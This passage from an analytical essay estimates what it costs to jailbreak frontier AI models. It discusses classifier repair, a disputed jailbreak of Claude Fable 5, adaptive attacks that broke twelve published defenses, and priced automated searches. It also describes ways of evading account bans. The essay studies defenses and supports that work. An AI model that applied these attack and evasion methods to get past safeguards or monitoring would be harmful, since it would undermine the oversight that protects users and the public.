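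The tests covered GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions, such as many-shot prompts with more examples. Across both groups, about 12 percent of attacks succeeded when the classifier learned only from the original examples, compared with 1.3 percent when it also learned from the generated variants.

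Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, but the measured increase may be a little too low because the researchers took the harmless training queries from the same public collection as the test queries. The result for many-shot prompts is still encouraging. This classifier only has to recognize the kind of prompt that contains many examples, whereas fine-tuning the main model has to stop the examples from influencing it.

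However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance instead of using adaptive attacks that probe the repaired classifier for weaknesses. They warn that attackers who know the method may be able to design around it. They started with Llama Guard 2, which is much older than the classifiers companies now use.

Repair makes continued access take more work. Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find. If it lasts a year, the attacker needs no further work during that time. If the provider blocks each jailbreak after two days and replacements take just as long to find, continuous access takes 15 hours of work a day. Somebody who needs answers over several months may give up, but an attacker who wants an agent to send one fraudulent email will have finished before the repair. Peng and colleagues similarly say that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if a single reply can do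 serious harm.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. When one of Fable 5's classifiers detected a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

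The company did not expect the safeguards to be perfect. It wanted any jailbreak to be either very hard to find or so narrow that it gave access to very little, and it relied on monitoring to catch those that got through.

Anthropic used what it calls a safety margin to keep jailbreaks narrow. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score at least 70. If it blocks everything from 70 upward, some harmful requests can get through with a disguise that lowers their score by only five points. If it blocks everything from 40 upward, the disguise has to lower the score by more than 30 points, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

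Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The approach works well against an attacker who improves a disguise gradually, because the early successes gain the attacker nothing. It helps less if somebody finds a disguise that makes a very harmful request look entirely innocent.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

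Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Using only prompts, they had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models.

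On June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

The government based its case on the danger of Mythos-class hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release and which the safeguards kept from the public. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios,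 in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the finding as isolated. The government also ran its own tests.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. In its later tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also complained about the process, and a source at the company said officials gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. An official, however, said the two sides had already talked for hours that day.

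Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who sided with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the prompts worked because they were the kind of request people make when repairing software. Other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this finding did little harm. It doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because somebody might improve a bypass that yields only minor flaws today so that it yields serious ones, and Fable 5 had more capabilities that a bypass could expose than the other models did. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. But nobody has publicly shown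 that the technique could be extended this way, and thousands of hours of testing had not produced a broad jailbreak.

According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan contrasted this demand with many experts' view that all current models are open to some jailbreaks and that no technical fix exists. Sacks's public request concerned only the reported jailbreak. If officials did make the stronger demand, they were asking for a defense that no amount of effort could defeat, and they later let Fable 5 return without one.

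### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it says the replies that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A US official told Axios that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic, however, reports that researchers at the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. These accounts could both be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still miss one technique.

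At a success rate below 1 percent, somebody repeating the technique would need more than 100 attempts on average to succeed, and the classifier would flag nearly all of them. Such a run of flags should be easy to notice, so repair and monitoring reinforce each other. But the figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic has not said how well the classifier handles attackers who revise that technique.

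The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right about the effect on defenders. The benefit is also modest, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities.

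The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. The repair and negotiations took less than three weeks, which is fast for a dispute involving several agencies, and nobody could use the model during that time. If the model had stayed online, anyone who knew the technique could have kept using it until the new classifier was ready.

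Developers can also reduce false positives after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to somebody developing a biological weapon. Over several weeks, the company consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85 percent. People asking about symptoms or lab results should benefit most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less.

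A provider can release a model with very broad safeguards and narrow them as its classifiers improve. The August update shrank the safety margin, which could make attacks easier unless the new classifier is accurate enough to compensate. Anthropic says it still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement doesn't include jailbreak success rates from before and after the change.

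### Disputed jailbreaks

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have freed Fable 5 from its restrictions, and offered as evidence screenshots on subjects including hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, already public information. It said it had also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

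Anthropic added that Pliny's approach got the model to continue after it had refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, and that this doesn't disable the separate classifiers. That is a reasonable defense for weapons, but it concedes a serious weakness for harmful characters, because the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard against them.

0DIN, a company that pays people to report jailbreaks, runs its whole collection of known jailbreaks against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown cut the Fable 5 test short, so the true number for that model may be higher.

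The trend suggests that attackers could reuse far fewer old jailbreaks on Fable 5 and would have to work harder to find new ones. But Hall does not say what counted as a working jailbreak, or whether any of the 11 got past both the classifiers and the model's refusals. The article also attributes the export controls to Pliny's claim, whereas Anthropic and several news reports attribute them to Amazon's.

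Of these claims, Anthropic has confirmed only Amazon's bypass, which it says fell within the safety margin. It said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and none appears to have been confirmed in July. After the model returned, the company invited researchers to submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks through the reporting service HackerOne. These reports may help settle such disputes with better evidence than screenshots.

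### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The argument over Amazon's report arose partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks related to hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

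| Axis | What it measures | How it relates to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools | Whether it is worth paying for |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | How many uses share the cost of finding it |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | The cost of using it |
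| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | The cost of finding it |

Only ease of weaponization and discoverability directly measure how much effort elicitation takes, and a higher score on either means less effort. Capability gain comes closer to measuring whether that effort is uncompetitive, because it compares the jailbreak with the attacker's other options. If capability gain is zero, the overall rating is zero regardless of the other scores. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had enabled a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

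By this standard, Amazon's finding would presumably score at or near zero, since weaker models could do the same. The comparison with other tools is sensible, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that supports its side of the dispute. Assessors can raise a rating, for example if a jailbreak exploits a flaw that will take a long time to repair, but they can't lower it below the calculated score.

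The discoverability score combines how hard a jailbreak is to find with whether it is being kept secret. A jailbreak can score zero because it takes months of specialist work to find or because a trusted person is keeping it secret. In the second case, somebody else might find it in an afternoon. A separate estimate of the hours or attempts needed would better measure how hard a jailbreak is to find.

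The scale also wasn't designed for harmful characters. It accompanies hacking classifiers that don't cover fraud and scams involving no malware, though other classifiers may cover some of them. A prompt that reliably turned an assistant into a swindler might get no rating. Anthropic could adapt the scale's axes to rate how much more persuasive the swindler is than one from a weaker model, and how many victims the same prompt works on.

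### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures depend on the provider running the model. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, the developer receives no queries, so it can't flag them, compare records or ban accounts. It can publish a repaired version, but people can keep using the old copies, and a jailbreak that works on those will work indefinitely. They can also leave out any classifier, or fine-tune the model until they no longer need a jailbreak. Governments can't recall the copies either. Moussouris notes that US export controls cannot restrict foreign models with downloadable weights, and in June she expected many of those models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

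An attacker who only wants dangerous content can use a downloaded model instead, which limits how much a provider can achieve by making its own model harder to attack. Monitoring and repair can still make a particular company's assistant harder to corrupt if the company looks for signs of a harmful character.

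## What attackers who adapt still have to pay

Most published success rates for new defenses come from attacks designed without those defenses in mind. When attackers could study twelve such defenses and adapt, they broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The safeguards that some companies run around their own models have held up better, and testers have begun to measure how much expert time and money it takes to break them. Both can be substantial on the best-defended topics, though an attacker can often avoid them by choosing another model or topic.

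### Why fixed attacks make a defense look strong

Developers who test a defense on a public collection of jailbreaks have often seen that collection, or a similar one, while building the defense. The test then mainly shows that the defense blocks the attacks they anticipated.

An attacker doesn't have to keep using prompts that fail. Suppose a known prompt works with probability p, and a search that takes S attempts turns up a new prompt that works with probability p′. The average number of attempts needed for n harmful answers is

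*n/p with the known prompt, or S + n/p′ with the new one*

Suppose the defense has cut p, the success rate of a known prompt, to 1 percent, and an attacker can find a new prompt that works 90 percent of the time after 500 attempts. On average, one answer then takes 100 attempts with the known prompt and about 501 with the new one, including the search, while twenty answers take 2,000 and about 522. A low success rate on fixed prompts therefore deters a person who wants one answer more than a person who wants many, unless somebody else has already found and posted a prompt that works.

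Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much adaptation helps. They object to testing defenses with fixed prompts or with generic automated attacks run on small budgets and not adjusted to the defense. For each of twelve published defenses, they chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work, adapted it, and gave it ample computing power. In some tests the attacker could see a detector's confidence score. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

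| Defense | What it does | Success rate in earlier tests | Success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Reroutes harmful activations | 4–10% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injected instructions | – | 100% |
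| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifies inputs | – | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies inputs | – | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | – | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a hidden test task | Near zero | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

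(A dash means that the paper's main text gives no separate figure, but most of the twelve had originally reported rates near zero. The earlier range for circuit breakers comes from the averages that Zou and colleagues found for their two models.)

Only RPO and circuit breakers address jailbreaks. The other ten defenses address prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a document or a tool's output to make an assistant act against its user's wishes. Liu and colleagues elicited malign replies in a similar way, by placing harmful answers in a tool's output. The prompt injection results are therefore relevant to harmful characters too, although nobody in this study was trying to produce one.

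The two figures for MELON give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps a defense. Attackers who knew nothing about the design succeeded three times in four, so keeping it secret would have only slightly increased the effort needed for each success.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, one automated method succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The participants' figure was easier to reach because a test counted as broken if any one of them broke it. Still, they found many working attacks, including 265 on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

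The study doesn't show what any of these attacks cost. Nasr and colleagues say they put no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense works at all. They add that a defense shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. That is a sensible standard for cryptography, but the cost of a day on a cluster may still deter people. Renting a hundred processors for a day at $2 an hour each, for example, would cost $4,800. The results therefore show that the cost of defeating these twelve defenses is finite, but not whether attackers could afford it.

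The researchers tested most of the defenses one at a time, whereas companies combine several. They report that stacking more detectors did not solve the problem in their tests. But the filters they attacked were mostly small classifiers, much weaker than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI now use.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Some of the best evidence on the companies' own systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, but more than seven hours to break the later one, which required a new jailbreak. The two attacks performed about equally well, so the defender had increased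 the expert time needed for a comparable attack roughly 40-fold.

Seven hours is a working day for a skilled attacker. AISI expects a novice would need far longer but gives no estimate. In Anthropic's own program, attackers had needed 27 hours on average for each universal jailbreak of its two separate classifiers, which suggests the time needed depends a good deal on who is attacking.

Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and both times come from requests about biological weapons, one of the topics that companies defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies (2025) of AISI put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, a thirtyfold difference. Davies also said models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

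AISI offers two explanations for the gap between topics. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one kind of request. Topics with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Both explanations suggest that harmful characters would take relatively little effort to draw out, because few safeguards target them and people have many harmless reasons to ask for them in fiction.

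By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The forbidden information they drew out was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. Claude Fable 5 came later, and at its launch, thousands of hours of testing by AISI and others had produced no universal jailbreak. AISI's perfect record may therefore have ended, although failing to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence than finding one.

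Models don't become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. In some cases capability may even help the attacker, because a strong model may understand a language or an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

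### Putting a price on a universal jailbreak

Hours are hard to compare between testers, so FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, estimates prices in dollars. Its AI Security Leaderboard, from July 2026, is based on work by Timm and colleagues. They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They drew the 1,000 random candidates from these and had one tester assemble the other 500.

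Each candidate went through three rounds in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In the first round, it had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests from the area. In the second, it had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. The last round used all 72 requests for the area, and a candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of them.

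A reply counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. One checked that the reply complied with the request, another that it stayed on the subject, and the third that it contained enough of the expected harmful details. In a comparison with human judgments on 600 replies, the graders counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. The published figures therefore probably understate the number of universal jailbreaks and overstate their cost.

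The published costs of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on each model in the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and may want it for a particular subject. The researchers therefore also estimated the cost of finding one, based on the price per attempt and the number of attempts needed. They raised the estimate where the successful candidates were near-duplicates, because a random search takes longer to find one idea with ten variations than to find any one of ten separate ideas.

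| Model | Attacker who drops weak candidates early | Attacker who tests every candidate fully |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |

These ranges cover four of the five areas. In the fifth, biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model, so even the two companies with weaker defenses seem to defend that area much better than the other four.

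The price can vary considerably with the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24, while the second method puts it at $206. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the researchers used, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single dollar figure.

### What the $14,000 bound covers

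Neither the random search nor the hand-built attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 1,000 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 3 in 1,000, Timm and colleagues assume that an attacker would have to try at least about 330 candidates for each success. Each success would therefore cost at least about $14,200.

The bound may be too high for an attacker who drops weak candidates after 8 attempts. Doing so made Grok and Gemini several times cheaper to break, yet the bound is the same as for an attacker who gives every candidate the full test of 103 attempts, so it seems to be based on something close to the full test each time. If nearly every candidate failed the first 8 attempts, an attacker who stopped there could try the same number of candidates for about 8/103 of the price, or $1,100, which would still be well above the price of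 a jailbreak for Grok.

A larger reservation is that the leaderboard left out every attack that searches against the live model, revising a prompt in light of the replies. Timm and colleagues say that running such searches for so many combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

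The $14,000 is a lower bound on what it costs to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol without adapting to them, and Nasr and colleagues have shown how misleading tests without adaptive attacks can be. The figure is still useful because many people who misuse models will only try prompts they found online. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that anyone could find the components of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

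### An automated search against deployed classifiers

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210. The leaderboard leaves out this kind of attack.

However, the dollar figures exclude most of the work behind the attack. AISI spent months developing the method. One researcher working on it for three months at $15,000 a month would have cost $45,000. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld some of the details, so most attackers would have to redo much of this work. Anyone who succeeded could then attack other systems for little more than the price of the queries.

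The search also took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less, but AISI acknowledges that it used accounts exempt from bans and that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closed an account after 100 flags, the attacker would lose 3,300 accounts. At $20 each, they would cost $66,000, 200 times as much as the queries. AISI recommends monitoring patterns across many exchanges because a better classifier for single exchanges may not stop such a search.

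Both companies have since developed countermeasures, but no one appears to have published what the same attack would cost on an ordinary account. Besides the classifiers, the system relies on the model's own refusals, which AISI overcame with a separate jailbreak. AISI describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. An attacker who wants a harmful character that no classifier screens for may need only this easier kind of jailbreak.

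### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak is also less useful to an attacker if it makes the model less capable, as some attacks on Claude Opus 4 did. This loss of capability, called the jailbreak tax, seems to be shrinking.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice tests in biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the task and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss as

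*loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy*

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent when it could reason at maximum length, which would lower a score of 80 percent to about 74 percent. The stronger models apparently had less trouble following complicated prompts while also answering the question.

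Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 percent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12 percent on the one that mostly required recall. In a preliminary experiment, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent on an agentic task. So the jailbreak tax could remain substantial for someone who wants a model to carry out a long project, though this evidence comes from only some of the jailbreaks.

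Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to weaken the model more. A very long many-shot prompt might therefore weaken it too, but the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues describe mostly relied on other techniques. AISI's automated search lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent. It also got 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest classifier, but the test scored single exchanges and so did not reflect any risk of a ban.

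On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker who needs the strongest available help may therefore find a difficult jailbreak worth the effort instead of settling for a weaker model. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less useful. Their tests covered scientific ability, so they don't show whether jailbreaking makes a model less convincing as a deceitful or cruel character.

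### Measuring robustness in computation

Dollars depend on a provider's prices, and counting queries treats a quick attempt and a slow one as equal. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting the arithmetic operations that an attack consumes. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it processes, so a text of L tokens takes

*operations ≈ 2 × N × L*

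The total includes running the target model, any other model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges whether the attack worked. Attacks that need the target's gradients, which indicate how changes to the prompt would affect the output, take more computation because the calculation also has to run backward through the network.

For each model and attack, the researchers plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent so far, and note the computation at which half have succeeded. This measure can reveal differences that an ordinary test would miss. If an attack succeeds on the first attempt against one model and on the tenth against another, its success rate within ten attempts is 100 percent for both, but the second model takes about ten times as much computation to break.

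Their results for four versions of Tulu 3 8B show how the amount of computation an attack required changed during post-training. The figures are in trillions of operations and are for attacks that use ready-made prompts, which required the least computation of the three kinds they tested.

| Stage of training | Computation to reach 50% | Success rate after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 9.2 | 100% |
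| After supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | 50% |
| After preference optimization | 40.9 | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the attack nearly six times as expensive, but the later stages reversed more than half of that increase. A developer who tested only the fine-tuned version would have overestimated how well the finished model resists attack. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning aimed at safety would have the same effect.

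In the researchers' tests, safety-focused reinforcement learning on a small Qwen 3 model raised the computation needed by 16 percent for the ready-made prompts and by 43 percent for an attack in which another model rewrites the request. But the attack that uses gradients succeeded more often after the training, on 67 percent of requests compared with 36 percent before. The computation needed to break a single model could also vary by a factor of about five between categories of harm.

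All these attacks take very little computation in absolute terms. The highest average that Ehghaghi and colleagues report for an attack that reached 50 percent on their main set of requests is 521 trillion operations, for the gradient-based attack on Tulu 3 after preference optimization. A processor that carries out 100 trillion operations a second would finish in about five seconds.

The researchers enter an attack's cost as infinite if it did not reach 50 percent success within ten attempts. This does not show that the cost is unbounded. The gradient attack on the fine-tuned Tulu 3 has an infinite cost by this measure, although it succeeded on 31 percent of the requests.

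Computation is a good unit for comparing automated attacks on open models, but it leaves out expert time and banned accounts, which probably make up most of the resources needed to break a well-defended commercial system. Some attackers can also avoid bans during most of their search by developing attacks privately on an open model and trying them on the target only at the end. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on one open model and tried them on another, 15 percent of the requests succeeded.

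Companies are also still working out how to grade how serious a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that resembles the one security experts use for software flaws. The system's criteria are similar to those in Anthropic's draft scale.

### The newest models

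AISI's timings and FAR.AI's prices predate the models released in November 2026. The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate was 1.4 percent on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9 percent on requests about biological ones. The rates were 2.3 and 3.3 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The newest reports do not include Claude Fable 5.2, and no one seems to have published how much money or expert time it takes to get past the safeguards of either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

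At a success rate of 1.4 percent, an attacker needs about 71 attempts on average for one success, and at 2.9 percent about 34. If each attempt cost five cents, one success would cost less than $4 on average at either rate. This is compatible with the $14,000 bound for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Gray Swan counts single successes, whereas Timm and colleagues priced a reusable prompt that works on three-quarters of the requests in an area. If a harmful character needs only one reply to do damage, the lower figure may be the better guide, even though the requests concerned weapons. But that figure is an average, and some requests may take thousands of attempts.

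Gray Swan also ran a public competition from November 16 to 27, in which people attacked models without knowing which ones they were attacking. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 percent. A success therefore took an average of about 330 attempts against Terra and 9 against Nemotron.

Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, although participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. Those who succeeded did so about 133 times on average. Some of them presumably tried harder, but skill probably explains much of the difference, as it did when Timm and colleagues compared random attacks with an expert's. An attack that takes a practiced attacker very little effort may therefore be too difficult for most people, at least until the practiced attacker shares a working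 prompt.

### Whether these prices are prohibitive

The table compares the main prices with the three meanings of "prohibitive".

| Price of a universal jailbreak | Unbounded? | Unaffordable? | Uncompetitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes of expert time (AISI's earlier system) | No | No | Only if another model needs no jailbreak |
| Over 7 hours of expert time (AISI's later system) | No | For most novices | Yes, if a similar model takes minutes |
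| About $58 or $278 (Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | No | No | No, these were the cheap options |
| Over $14,000 with fixed attacks (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not shown | For many individuals | Yes, by a factor of about 50 or more |
| $330 or $210, plus development and banned accounts (AISI's automated search) | No | For people who lack the method | Probably, if a weaker model is good enough |

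None of these results shows that breaking a defense takes unlimited money or effort. The closest is the failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but those attacks did not adapt. The stronger safeguards put universal jailbreaks beyond most casual users, but a criminal group or a government could supply any of the money or labor listed in the table, whether $14,000 or several months of a researcher's time.

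There is a much stronger case that these safeguards impose an uncompetitive cost. In July 2026, an attacker who wanted help with chemical weapons or hacking had little reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5 when a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost a few hundred dollars at most. Fable 5 would have been worth the extra money only for a task that Grok could not do. Sending attackers to Grok benefits the company that made Fable 5, but it benefits the public only to the extent that Grok gives worse help. Biology may be an exception, since the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models.

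Downloadable models limit how long such an advantage lasts. In 2025, AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the leading closed models. By that estimate, a capability that only a well-guarded model has today will be available in less than a year in models whose safeguards can be removed. AISI argues that the delay is still valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

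How easy it is to draw a harmful character out of Grok is irrelevant to an attacker whose target is a particular company's assistant that runs on Claude, and no one has measured how much effort that would take. The nearest results are not reassuring. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to get harmful content outside biology, and adaptive attackers got past all ten of the prompt-injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.
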